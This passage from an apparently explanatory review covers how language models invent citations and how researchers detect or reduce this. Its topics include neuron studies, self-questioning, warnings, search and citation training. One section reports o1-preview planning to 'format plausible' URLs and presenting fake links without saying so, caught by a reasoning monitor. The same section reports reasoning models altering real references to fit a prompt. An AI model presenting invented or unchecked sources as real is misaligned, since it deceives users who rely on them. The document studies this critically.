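The comparison with random neurons looks more favourable. Switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones in four of the five fields, and Chen and colleagues treated the fifth, venues, as a tie. The p-value was 0.062, meaning that a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time if the choice of neurons made no difference. The experiment was too small to get below the usual threshold of 5%, because with only four comparisons their test can't give a p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625, however consistent the results.

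Much of the advantage also comes from the damage done by switching off random neurons, which accounts for 16.4 points of the 22.9-point gap between the two conditions for titles. It is strange that switching off about one random neuron in 8,000 does so much damage. A larger test, with all 50 topics and random neurons amplified as well as switched off, would give a much clearer answer. For now, the experiment supports the claim that these neurons influence references, but it is only weak evidence that they cause the errors.

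Later tests of the original H-neurons raise similar doubts. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers in six domains, including law, science and computer code, on five small models. The classifiers' average AUC was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains. Switching the neurons off in three of the models changed the error rate by only 0.19 percentage points, no more than chance would explain. However, several of the tasks asked the model to choose a label, such as whether a financial statement was positive, and a wrong label isn't an invention in the way a false reference is.

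Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, stayed closer to the original experiment, using factual questions and two versions of Gemma 3 4B. They confirmed that a few neurons can predict wrong answers, but not that these neurons are special. In the general version, the activity of 19 of the 22 selected neurons closely tracked that of neurons the method had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data also gave only partly overlapping sets. The method seems to pick a few representatives from larger groups that carry much the same information. Chen and colleagues address this problem with their second penalty and repeated sampling, but don't report how many close substitutes their neurons have.

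Cavus and colleagues also switched the neurons off. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they switched off random neurons. They count this as evidence that the neurons affect behaviour, but if the neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Their scoring treated a refusal as a wrong answer, so part of the fall could come from the model declining to answer more often. In a test of references, more refusals would be an improvement if they replaced invented works.

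## Can a model tell that it is inventing a source, and does it say so?

A capable language model can often tell real titles from ones it invented when asked about each one afterwards. But it doesn't reliably use this ability while writing a reference list, and how often it warns the user varies widely between models and prompts.

### Questioning a model about its own titles

Agrawal and colleagues tried to detect invented titles using only the model that wrote them. They borrowed an idea from detectives, who interview people separately and ask open questions because agreement on details is more informative than everyone answering "yes".

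A direct query asks the model whether a paper with a given title exists. The researchers sampled ten answers to each and used the share that contained "yes" as the score. An indirect query asks who wrote the paper. The researchers asked this in three separate sessions, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers, and then had the same model rate how much the author lists overlapped. The average overlap was the score.

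One example is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked directly whether this paper exists, the model says yes. If it did so all ten times, the title would score 1 and pass as real. When asked who wrote it, the model names Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another, and Mark Braverman and three others in a third. No two lists share a name, so the indirect score is 0 and the title counts as invented. The model can easily repeat a "yes", but if it has no author list to recall, it has to make up a new one each time.

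The test used 200 topics drawn at random from a standard classification of computing research. Six models each generated five titles per topic, or 1,000 titles per model. The web search described earlier indicated that GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, Llama 2 70B 66.2% and GPT-3 73.6%.

For GPT-4, the indirect query had an AUC of 0.878 and the plainest direct query 0.887 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Indirect queries worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining the two kinds worked best for every model. Neither kind worked well for GPT-3 or the smaller Llama models.

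Agrawal and colleagues also list the indirect scores of 30 real and 30 invented GPT-4 titles, sampled at random:

| Indirect score | Real titles | Invented titles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 26 |
| Above 0, up to 0.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Above 0.5, below 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 19 | 1 |

Going by these samples, a user who kept only titles that score above 0.5 would keep 70% of the real titles and about 7% of the invented ones. Of GPT-4's 1,000 titles, that would leave roughly 372 real and 31 invented, so the fabrication rate would fall from 46.8% to about 8%. This estimate is rough because the samples contain only 30 titles of each kind.

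A filter of this kind also discards some real titles. "Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning", a standard textbook, scored 1, while "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization", a real but much more specialised title, scored 0. GPT-4 could produce the second title but not its authors. Such a filter would probably strengthen models' existing popularity bias.

### Titles blended from real ones

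The indirect query fails when an invented title closely resembles a real one with well-known authors. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". In all three sessions, it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as the authors, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. It also invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", and in two of three sessions it named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

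Some blends are detected. "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could be a combination of two existing titles, but it scored 0, perhaps because no single author is strongly associated with those words. Consistent answers show that the model reliably associates a title with certain names, usually but not always because the work exists.

Direct queries have a different weakness, in that the model tends to accept titles that merely sound plausible, such as "A survey on X" for an active research topic X. Somebody has usually written a survey of such a topic, though perhaps not under that title.

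### Does the fault lie in how the model writes?

Agrawal and colleagues infer that invented references come partly from how models generate text, not only from what they learned. If GPT-4 can recognise many of its inventions afterwards, its weights must hold information that could have prevented some of them.

The filtering example partly supports this, because it uses the same weights and leaves far fewer invented titles. But filtering only discards titles, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 could have named a real paper in place of each invented one. The check also needs a complete title, while the model has to choose each word before the title is finished. A program could get around this by having the model write several candidates and question itself about each one before the user sees any. Agrawal and colleagues consider their own version too expensive to be practical. Their experiments on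 the three OpenAI models used about 6.6 million tokens.

The inference is weaker for small models. Llama 2 7B's answers barely separated real titles from invented ones, so it may lack the information needed to distinguish them. Training also determines how readily a model writes a doubtful title or replies that it can't recall one.

A later result from a model's internals is consistent with the GPT-4 experiment. Naboulsi trained a probe that separated real from fabricated citations in Tülu 3 8B with an AUC of 0.886, but cautions that this doesn't show the model knows which are fake.

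### Fictional references that come with a warning

A model's ability to recognise an invented source helps readers only if the model tells them the source is invented. To test ChatGPT as a research librarian, Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 20 influential articles on each of 25 topics in psychology (*ChatGPT as Research Scientist*). The topics ranged from broad ones, such as bias and discrimination, to very narrow ones, such as using one particular test of bias to predict dental outcomes.

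Sometimes the model added a remark such as "Please keep in mind that these references might not be real." Lehr and colleagues excluded those references and, for each model, analysed 500 that it had presented as real. They found that 36.0% were fictional for GPT-3.5 and 5.4% for GPT-4, counting real papers credited to the wrong authors as fictional.

Counting the references that the models flagged as fictional raises the share of invented references to 39.1% for GPT-3.5 and 23.1% for GPT-4. GPT-4 flagged 84.3% of its fictional references, compared with 12.2% for GPT-3.5. About half of GPT-4's apparent lead therefore came from its warnings rather than from inventing fewer references.

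The warnings weren't very precise, however. Judging by the percentages, GPT-4 wrote about 744 references, of which 172 were fictional, and it flagged 145 of those. It presented 500 references as real, which leaves 244. If it flagged all 244, about 99 of its warnings concerned works that weren't fictional. A remark that covers a whole list would have this effect, because the reader can't tell from it which entries to distrust.

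Lehr and colleagues don't know why GPT-4 acknowledged inventing sources so much more than its predecessor did. OpenAI may have trained it to do so, or the behaviour may have come with greater scale. On the narrowest topics, the models also became more likely to respond that they knew of no suitable articles.

Missing details were another warning sign. Of the references that lacked details such as the year or page numbers, 62.4% were fictional, compared with 14.3% of the complete ones. Lehr and colleagues suggest that complete references set a more formal tone, which makes invention less likely. Another explanation may be that a model can more easily fill in every field for a work it has memorized.

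### What o1 wrote before it invented links

Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning sometimes mentions limits that the answer leaves out. OpenAI's (2024) system card, a report on safety testing for the early reasoning model o1-preview, describes a monitor built on GPT-4o that checked the model's reasoning and answers for signs of deception.

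The monitor checked 102,443 responses to artificial prompts and flagged 811 of them. OpenAI classified 389 (0.38% of all responses) as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that the reasoning contained some evidence that the model knew its answer was incorrect. These occurred mainly when the model was asked for articles, websites or books that it couldn't easily verify without internet access.

In OpenAI's example, a user who has been discussing brownie recipes asks for more references. The model writes in its reasoning that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It then lists a dozen recipes without mentioning this limitation. The first recipe has a link to a page on the baking site Sally's Baking Addiction. OpenAI describes the links as fake.

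The 0.38% is a share of all responses, including those to prompts that had nothing to do with references. OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts asked for sources, so the rate among those prompts could be far higher. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small test set, but we can't work out from that how many of the 389 cases it classified correctly.

In the December card for the finished o1 model, OpenAI (2024) reports only 43 such cases among the same number of responses, or 0.04%. The example this time is a supposed *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation* paper on X-ray optics that OpenAI couldn't find in a quick search. OpenAI says the reasoning suggests that the model knew it couldn't find references, but the published extract leaves out that part and includes only a statement that references will follow.

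The fall from 389 to 43 doesn't show that o1 invented fewer references, because the monitor counts only cases in which the reasoning reveals the invention. It would miss a paper invented without comment. OpenAI also warns that written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Later system cards also address invention more generally. Anthropic, for instance, describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. This broad measure doesn't show how often a model gives a reference after expressing doubt about it in its reasoning.

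### Mistake or misrepresentation?

A false reference is a mistake if the model treats it as real every time it is asked, as GPT-4 did with its Hillier and Lieberman title. It is a misrepresentation if the model presents the reference as real despite having information that casts doubt on it. People disagree about whether o1-preview's brownie links were mistakes or misrepresentations.

The Alignment Forum post *why is o1 so deceptive* argues that the fake links are misrepresentation, because the user wanted real references and the model, if asked, would presumably have said so. OpenAI finds it encouraging that its monitor found no deception for any purpose other than satisfying the user's request, but fake links only appear to satisfy a request for references.

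A commenter on the post gives reasons to think the links were a mistake. Sally's Baking Addiction is a real website with many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o seemed to treat the link as real when the commenter asked about it. Models can also reproduce some web addresses correctly from memory. On this reading, the remark about not retrieving URLs means only that the model couldn't check its guesses.

The commenter tested a different model, so the result is only indirect evidence about o1-preview. The reasoning OpenAI published includes a note that o1-preview couldn't check the links, but it doesn't show that the model had identified any particular link as false. Even so, the answer gave the user no hint that the links were unchecked. Leaving out that uncertainty misrepresents how reliable the references are, whether or not the model was trying to deceive.

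Most studies of invented references have no such reasoning to examine. Naboulsi says the experiments on citation prompts don't support a claim of deception, because a model that doesn't internally distinguish real references from invented ones could behave the same way. It may just be following the instruction to cite.

Training could encourage this without teaching a model to deceive. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier to choose between answers using only surface features of their citations, such as their number and format. It chose the final version of OLMo 2 over its base model in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. An evaluator who counts sources without checking them would therefore favour the model that cites more, even if it invents many of them. But Naboulsi didn't vary the reward during training, so the experiment doesn't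 show that the behaviour arose this way.

Another test is to request references that a model can't easily supply. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Researchers in these areas publish mostly at conferences, so few of the suitable papers a model could cite are in journals. The prompt required the models to fill in every field of each reference and allowed no explanation. Each column of the table describes 250 references.

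| | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real work, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real work, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| No such work | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real work with accurate details | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

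(The rows overlap, because an accurately described conference paper counts in both the first and the last.)

With little or no reasoning, the models mostly ignored the restriction and named conference papers. With more reasoning, they followed it far more often, but the share of real papers with altered details roughly doubled. One reference listed "Autoformer", a well-known conference paper, as an IEEE journal article with an invented issue and page range. Both models also invented more works, though the increase for GPT-5.2 was small enough to be chance. Of the 57 works invented with reasoning on, 25 were surveys, which direct queries often fail to catch.

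Niimi concludes that reasoning models distort facts they demonstrably possess. If so, these corrupted references are closer to misrepresentation than to error. But Niimi infers from the high citation count of "Autoformer" that the model had learned where the paper was published, and didn't examine the model's reasoning. The prompt also didn't let the models answer that they couldn't recall a suitable journal article. Reasoning doesn't always make references worse, since it improved GPT-5.2's accuracy.

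### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence in a legal citation can be nearly useless. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free models which article of a data protection law covers a given matter. Half the questions concerned the European Union's GDPR and half the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law. The models had to state their confidence, and they could answer that they were unsure or that no such article existed.

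The models stated an average confidence of 0.91 in fabricated citations and 0.95 in correct answers. They gave 91.1% of the fabrications a confidence of 0.8 or more. Most of these citations named a real article of law that didn't cover the matter. A confidence cut-off strict enough to remove them would also have removed most of the correct answers.

Some of the questions were traps that no article could answer. The models correctly declined to answer 89.3% of the GDPR traps but only 50.0% of the Saudi ones. They seem to have known the GDPR well enough to tell when a provision was missing from it, but not the Saudi law.

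Other models may give more useful estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with general multiple-choice questions, found large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence and was clearly more confident when it was right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always stated either about 25%, the level of a blind guess, or 80% to 100%. These results may not carry over to references.

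Developers can also use the probabilities a model gives its own tokens. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trained six small open-weight models to abstain when these probabilities were low. This worked about as well as training with answers marked right or wrong, but it couldn't catch false facts that the models produced with high confidence. It would probably also miss references like the one to Hillier and Lieberman.

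### Declining to name a source

Naboulsi found that 12 open-weight models included a citation in 67.7% of their answers when asked a plain question, but in 31.9% when also told that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. Leaving out a citation avoids a false one, but it is less informative than telling the user that the model can't recall a source.

Few models decline without such encouragement. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time. Both explained that they couldn't supply reliable details. The other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did.

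When Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference, it seems to have withheld many real ones along with the invented ones. If it had declined mainly when it was about to invent something, few of its remaining references would have been fabricated, but about a fifth were. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that rarely declined, fabricated between 13.0% and 22.4%, judging by the other figures in the study. It also named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses, while Opus 4.8 did so in at most 37.7%. The comparison is approximate because the two models may not have received exactly the same mix of passages.

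## Can a model be taught to cite what it learned from?

A model can be taught to do this to a limited extent. Researchers have trained small language models to name the document that contains a fact, and the best of them name the right one roughly a quarter to a half of the time. Simpler methods bring a model's wording closer to a trusted source but don't tell the reader where to look. Even a correct citation usually shows only that the document agrees with the answer, not that the model learned the answer from it.

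### How training separates facts from their sources

Developers usually cut long training documents into pieces and, to keep the processors busy, join several unrelated documents into one sequence with a marker between them. The model's predictions can then draw on text from a neighbouring document. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, found that this mixing severely hurt their early attempts to teach citation, because the model linked a document's label to facts from its neighbours.

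Many documents also lack a usable label. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write titles for web pages whose own titles were missing or poor. Even when a document has a title, next-token prediction doesn't require the model to recall it after stating a fact from the document.

The order of the text may matter too. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), models given a sentence from a passage they had memorised could easily produce the next sentence, but had much more trouble producing the previous one. A paper's title comes before its findings, so recalling the title from a finding may be harder than recalling a finding from the title.

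### Asking for Wikipedia

The cheapest remedy is to change the prompt. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and measured how much of each answer matched Wikipedia word for word. Their measure, the QUIP-Score, is

QUIP-Score = 25-character strings in the answer that also occur in the corpus ÷ all 25-character strings in the answer

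The strings overlap, so an answer of 100 characters contains 76 of them. If the model copies all 100 characters from Wikipedia, the score is 100%. If it changes only the 50th character, 25 of the strings contain the change. Assuming those 25 appear nowhere in Wikipedia, the score falls to 51/76, or 67%. Even accurate paraphrases therefore score badly. Unrelated text still scores above zero because common phrases match by chance. Documents from a large mixed collection averaged 17%.

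The best instruction to ChatGPT was to use only information attributable to Wikipedia. It raised the answers' overlap with Wikipedia from 32.8% to 37.0% on questions people had typed into Google, while an instruction to use Reddit lowered it to 26.5%. Across the other models and question sets, the relative gains ranged from 5% to 105%. The method also worked for other sources, such as the United States tax code, where it raised overlap from 4.4% to 13.3%.

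A higher score usually went with fewer inventions. When Weller and colleagues checked samples of 50 answers by hand, they found hallucinations in 20% of those that scored below 25% and in 6% of those that scored above 75%. But an answer can be close to Wikipedia and still be wrong. Asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about what "only you can" do, one model answered "Only you can remember", with an explanation that matched Wikipedia better than its first attempt had. (The slogan is about preventing forest fires.)

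The score also doesn't identify a source, because the software reports only whether a string occurs somewhere in Wikipedia, not on which page. The matching strings in one answer may come from dozens of pages, so a model could score 100% and still cite the wrong article.

### Reciting before answering

A model can also write out a relevant passage from memory before it answers. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a student who is asked for the tenth decimal of pi. The student has probably never read that the tenth decimal is 5, but can recite 3.1415926535 and count.

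Sun and colleagues showed models a few example questions with supporting passages, had them write 20 recitations for each new question, and took the most common answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 62B from 20.5% to 26.5%. Some of the gain came from voting, since step-by-step reasoning with a vote over 20 attempts reached 23.7%.

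In one version that comes close to citation, the model first writes a "passage hint", made up of a Wikipedia article's title, its section headings and a paragraph number, and then recites that paragraph. Sun and colleagues had to train the models to do this, because section titles are usually missing from the training text. The hint isn't evidence in itself, because a model can recite a passage that no article contains. A false recitation also tends to produce a false answer.

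### Rewarding quotation

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained models to quote more, using the QUIP-Score as the reward. They had Llama 2 7B Chat write several answers to each of 20,000 questions. They then paired answers of similar length that differed in how much they quoted Wikipedia, and trained the model to prefer the one that quoted more.

The average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on new questions of the same kind, and from 26.8% to 41.4% on questions from a Reddit forum. Similar training raised the base model's score from 25.7% to 59.2% when it continued Wikipedia articles. The chat model's scores on four tests of general ability fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

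Quoting sometimes improved the answers too. When asked who had won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award the most times, the original model named LeBron James with four, but credited Bill Russell with five in the same sentence. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with six, in wording taken largely from Wikipedia.

A reader can search for a quoted sentence, which is easier than checking a paraphrase. But the reward is much the same for many short matches as for one long quotation, and the model still doesn't name the page it quotes.

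### Teaching a model the labels

Khalifa and colleagues put the label into the training text. They generated 100,000 short documents, each mixing facts about two to four fictional people, such as where they studied or worked. Each document's identifier joined the first three letters of the people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pre-training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents, and then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite an identifier. The fine-tuning questions covered only half the documents, and the main test used the other half.

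The identifier's position made a large difference. An identifier placed once at the start or end of a document was almost useless, probably because the model linked it to the whole text and not to individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both right about 42% of the time. A single identifier at the end also worked if the model wrote out the rest of the document between its answer and the citation.

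The surnames gave the model a hint, since the identifier for a question about Lora Johnston was likely to contain "joh". When Khalifa and colleagues used random eight-digit numbers instead, the share of correct citations fell only to 39.8%, so the hint explains little of the result.

Repeating the identifiers added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating individual facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

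### From invented biographies to real documents

Huang and colleagues tried this on a more realistic collection of 392 million tokens from Wikipedia, web pages, research papers and newly written fictional documents. They used each document's title as its identifier, and when the model cited a source, the software let it choose only from titles in the collection. The model therefore couldn't invent a reference, but it could still pick the wrong one.

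Adding the title after each chunk of text, a method called passive indexing, barely helped. An alternative, active indexing, adds two kinds of exercise written by other language models. One is a question about a detail in a named document. The other is an answer that combines facts from two to four documents and gives a title after each statement.

The table shows the percentage of correct citations for Qwen2.5 7B and for GPT-4.1 with three examples in its prompt. For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counted as correct if software judged that the cited document supported the claim. For the other two groups, the citation had to name the document the question was written from.

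| | Wikipedia | Web pages | Research papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned only | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen, passive indexing | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen, active indexing | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% for the accuracy of its answers about research papers but cited none of the papers correctly. The comparison is harsh, because the model had to write each title from memory instead of choosing from a list, and it could not have learned the web titles that a language model had made up for the experiment. Still, the result shows that a model's knowledge of a subject is a poor guide to its ability to name the source.

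Even without indexing, Qwen did fairly well on Wikipedia, whose titles are easy to guess. In a preliminary test, a small Llama model named the right Wikipedia page for 59.6% of trivia questions but answered only 34.7% correctly.

Huang and colleagues therefore checked whether active indexing had taught a model more than how to guess from titles. They trained a model on the fictional documents alone and ranked all the titles by their similarity to each question and answer. Citations were correct 55.9% of the time when the true title was among the closest and 40.0% of the time when hundreds of other titles were typically closer, so most of the model's success doesn't depend on an obvious title.

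Some errors did come from titles. Asked how Boston was closing its digital divide, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which sounds relevant, but the answer was in a document with a vaguer title about the city's infrastructure plans.

The model could also memorise more labels without getting better at using them. With passive indexing, more repetition raised its accuracy at naming a document when given its full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the two figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

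The training made the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text and answering trivia questions, but most of the damage seems to have come from the narrow set of documents rather than the citations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.7 to 26.5 on Wikipedia text after active indexing on the fictional documents, but training on the same documents without titles or exercises raised it to 32.2. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 50.5% with active indexing, and to almost the same level without titles.

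### Did the named document shape the answer?

A citation is faithful if the document it names helped to produce the answer, and does not merely agree with it.

The biography experiment comes closest to showing faithful citation. The people were fictional and each fact belonged to a single document, so a model that had learned a fact could only have learned it from that document or a reshuffled copy. But the training objective leaves a gap:

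P(answer | question) × P(identifier | question, answer)

The model produces the answer first and then an identifier that fits it. It could therefore recall the fact and the identifier in different ways, so even a correct identifier doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

The gap is wider with real documents. Qwen had probably read many of the Wikipedia articles, or other pages with the same facts, long before Huang and colleagues taught it the titles. A correct title therefore shows that the model can match a fact to a page that supports it, but not that the model learned the fact from that page.

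Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing closes this gap, because it presents each fact together with its document's title. However, the method added about seven tokens of synthetic text for every original token, so the model may have learned a fact from an exercise instead of the document. The exercises can also contain errors. In one example from their paper, about the director Jack Arnold, the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* is dated to the 1950s, but it ran from 1971 to 1973. If a model repeated the mistake and cited Arnold's Wikipedia page, it would attribute to that page an error that another language model may have introduced.

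The same gap appeared when Abbas and colleagues gave models passages to cite. The larger models usually cited a passage even when they answered from memory. When an answer did come from the passages, these models cited one that contained it in 85.7% to 99.5% of cases, so they were capable of citing properly.

The direct test is to retrain the model with the document changed or left out, which is practical for small models. The shortest training run on Qwen 7B took 43 hours on a single graphics processor.

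### Tracing an answer back to the training text

Other tools search the training data after the model has answered, without changing the model. OLMoTrace looks for text that matches the answer word for word. Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so the software can find the longest match for any part of an answer without reading all the text. It keeps the matches made of the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of average length, and shows up to ten documents for each.

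A match proves only that the words were in the training data, and the document may use them to make a different claim. The method also misses sources that the model has reworded. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of longer code snippets with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share.

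TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues used to estimate influence, addresses cause more directly. It compares the change that training on a passage would make to the model's weights with the change that would make the answer more probable. A high score is evidence that the passage can push the finished model toward the answer, but it doesn't show what happened during training. When the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, the highest-scoring passage described a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such common facts early, so passages that state them have little effect by the end of training.

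Researchers can measure these errors only if they know the true source. *DataDignity* (2026) provides a test that uses 3,537 encyclopedia articles about made-up things. Researchers train a model on the articles and check whether a tracing method can distinguish the article behind an answer from lookalikes that share its topic or wording but don't support the answer.

A coarser approach is to have the model name the dataset instead of the document. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, each with its own tag. The models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. Mo and colleagues decided against labelling every example because of the cost, and because they think behaviour usually comes from many examples together.

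Their result is weaker evidence than it appears that a model can identify where it learned something. The test questions were not in the training data, so the model had to judge which dataset they resembled. A separate classifier that saw only the finished text did slightly better, at about 98%. Tags like these could help a developer find a bad dataset, but a reader who wants a reference needs to know the specific document.

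### Scale, updates and closed data

The collection in the *Cite Pretrain* experiments is nearly 12,000 times smaller than the training text of OLMo 2. Larger models cited better, and the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen reached 40.9% on Wikipedia. Citations were still improving when the exercises reached 16 times the length of the original text. But a larger collection has more documents that a model could confuse with each other. At the ratio of exercises to original text that Huang and colleagues used in their main experiment, OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 32 trillion more tokens of exercises. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources worth citing, such as Wikipedia, which would considerably reduce the extra training needed.

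Tracing influence is hard to do at scale. TrackStar's index for 365 million passages takes up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, an index of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would need about 750 terabytes. OLMoTrace covers all of that text, but only because it searches for matching words and doesn't use the model's weights.

A model that cites from memory also can't cite papers published after its training or account for later retractions. Developers would have to train it again to update it, and the rise in perplexity shows that adding a narrow set of documents can damage other abilities. With a search index, they can add new papers or remove retracted ones without changing the model.

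For most commercial models, outsiders can't test any of this because the training data is private. The companies could run a tool like OLMoTrace on their own data, but showing the matches might expose personal information or copyrighted text. If a closed model named the document it learned a fact from, a user could check whether the document exists and supports the claim, but not whether it was in the training data.

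## Does searching or automatic checking solve the problem?

Searching prevents most invented references, but models with web search still invent a small share of their links, and many of the real pages they cite don't support the claim. Automatic checkers can catch most false references, but when few references are false, most of the works they flag are real.

### What retrieval changes

When a search tool returns a page, the page's address becomes part of the text the model is reading. The model can then copy the address token by token, which is much easier than recalling it. Copying can still go wrong, so some systems don't let the model write references at all. Tay describes one such design:

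1. The database gives every passage an identifier and sends it to the model along with the passage.
2. The model answers the question, using only these identifiers as citations.
3. Ordinary software checks that each identifier belongs to a passage the search returned.
4. The software replaces each identifier with the full reference from the database.

This design suits tools that search a fixed collection of papers, but assistants that search the open web can't easily adopt it.

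Assistants that can search the web can still give false sources in several ways, the simplest being that the model doesn't search. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models that could search the web. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search in response to 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 58%, Grok 4.3 to 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 83%. The developers' instructions explain part of such differences. OpenAI's o4-mini ran a search in response to 634 prompts under its own instructions, but to only 478 when given the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat.

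A model that searches may mix the results with what it remembers. In conversations donated by 613 users, about 5% of the links that ChatGPT and Claude cited were not among the search results, compared with less than 1% for Grok and none for DeepSeek. Most of these links presumably came from memory, though users may have pasted some in. A model can also miscopy a link, or attach a correct link to a claim that the page doesn't support.

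### Dead links and invented links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers to 100 research questions. The answers came from eight models with web search and two deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. If a page failed to load, the software looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A copy showed that the page had once existed, and Rao and colleagues counted dead links without one as invented.

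| System | Links | Dead | Invented | Once existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o Search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
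| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

(These links add up to about 23,300. The paper's headline figure of 53,090 presumably includes models that it left out of the analysis.)

Together, the two agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other eight models. Gemini's agent accounts for the whole gap, since OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than most of the ordinary models. Running many searches therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that Gemini's agent may blend several addresses it has read into a new one, while OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited. They couldn't inspect either system to check.

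The four ordinary OpenAI models produced about 109 dead links between them, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Search engines usually list some pages that have since disappeared, so these models were probably writing at least some addresses from memory.

The archive is incomplete, so this method also counts some real pages as invented. Amani and colleagues used the same categories on newer models and classed only 1% to 2% of cited links as invented. Some of the links they classed as invented had come straight from search results, so those pages probably existed. The lower rate suggests that newer models invent fewer links, but the prompts were also different.

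Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, using questions from 32 fields. The share of dead links was 8.2% overall and ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. But the software took the links from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers, so the rates may reflect outdated search indexes more than what the models wrote.

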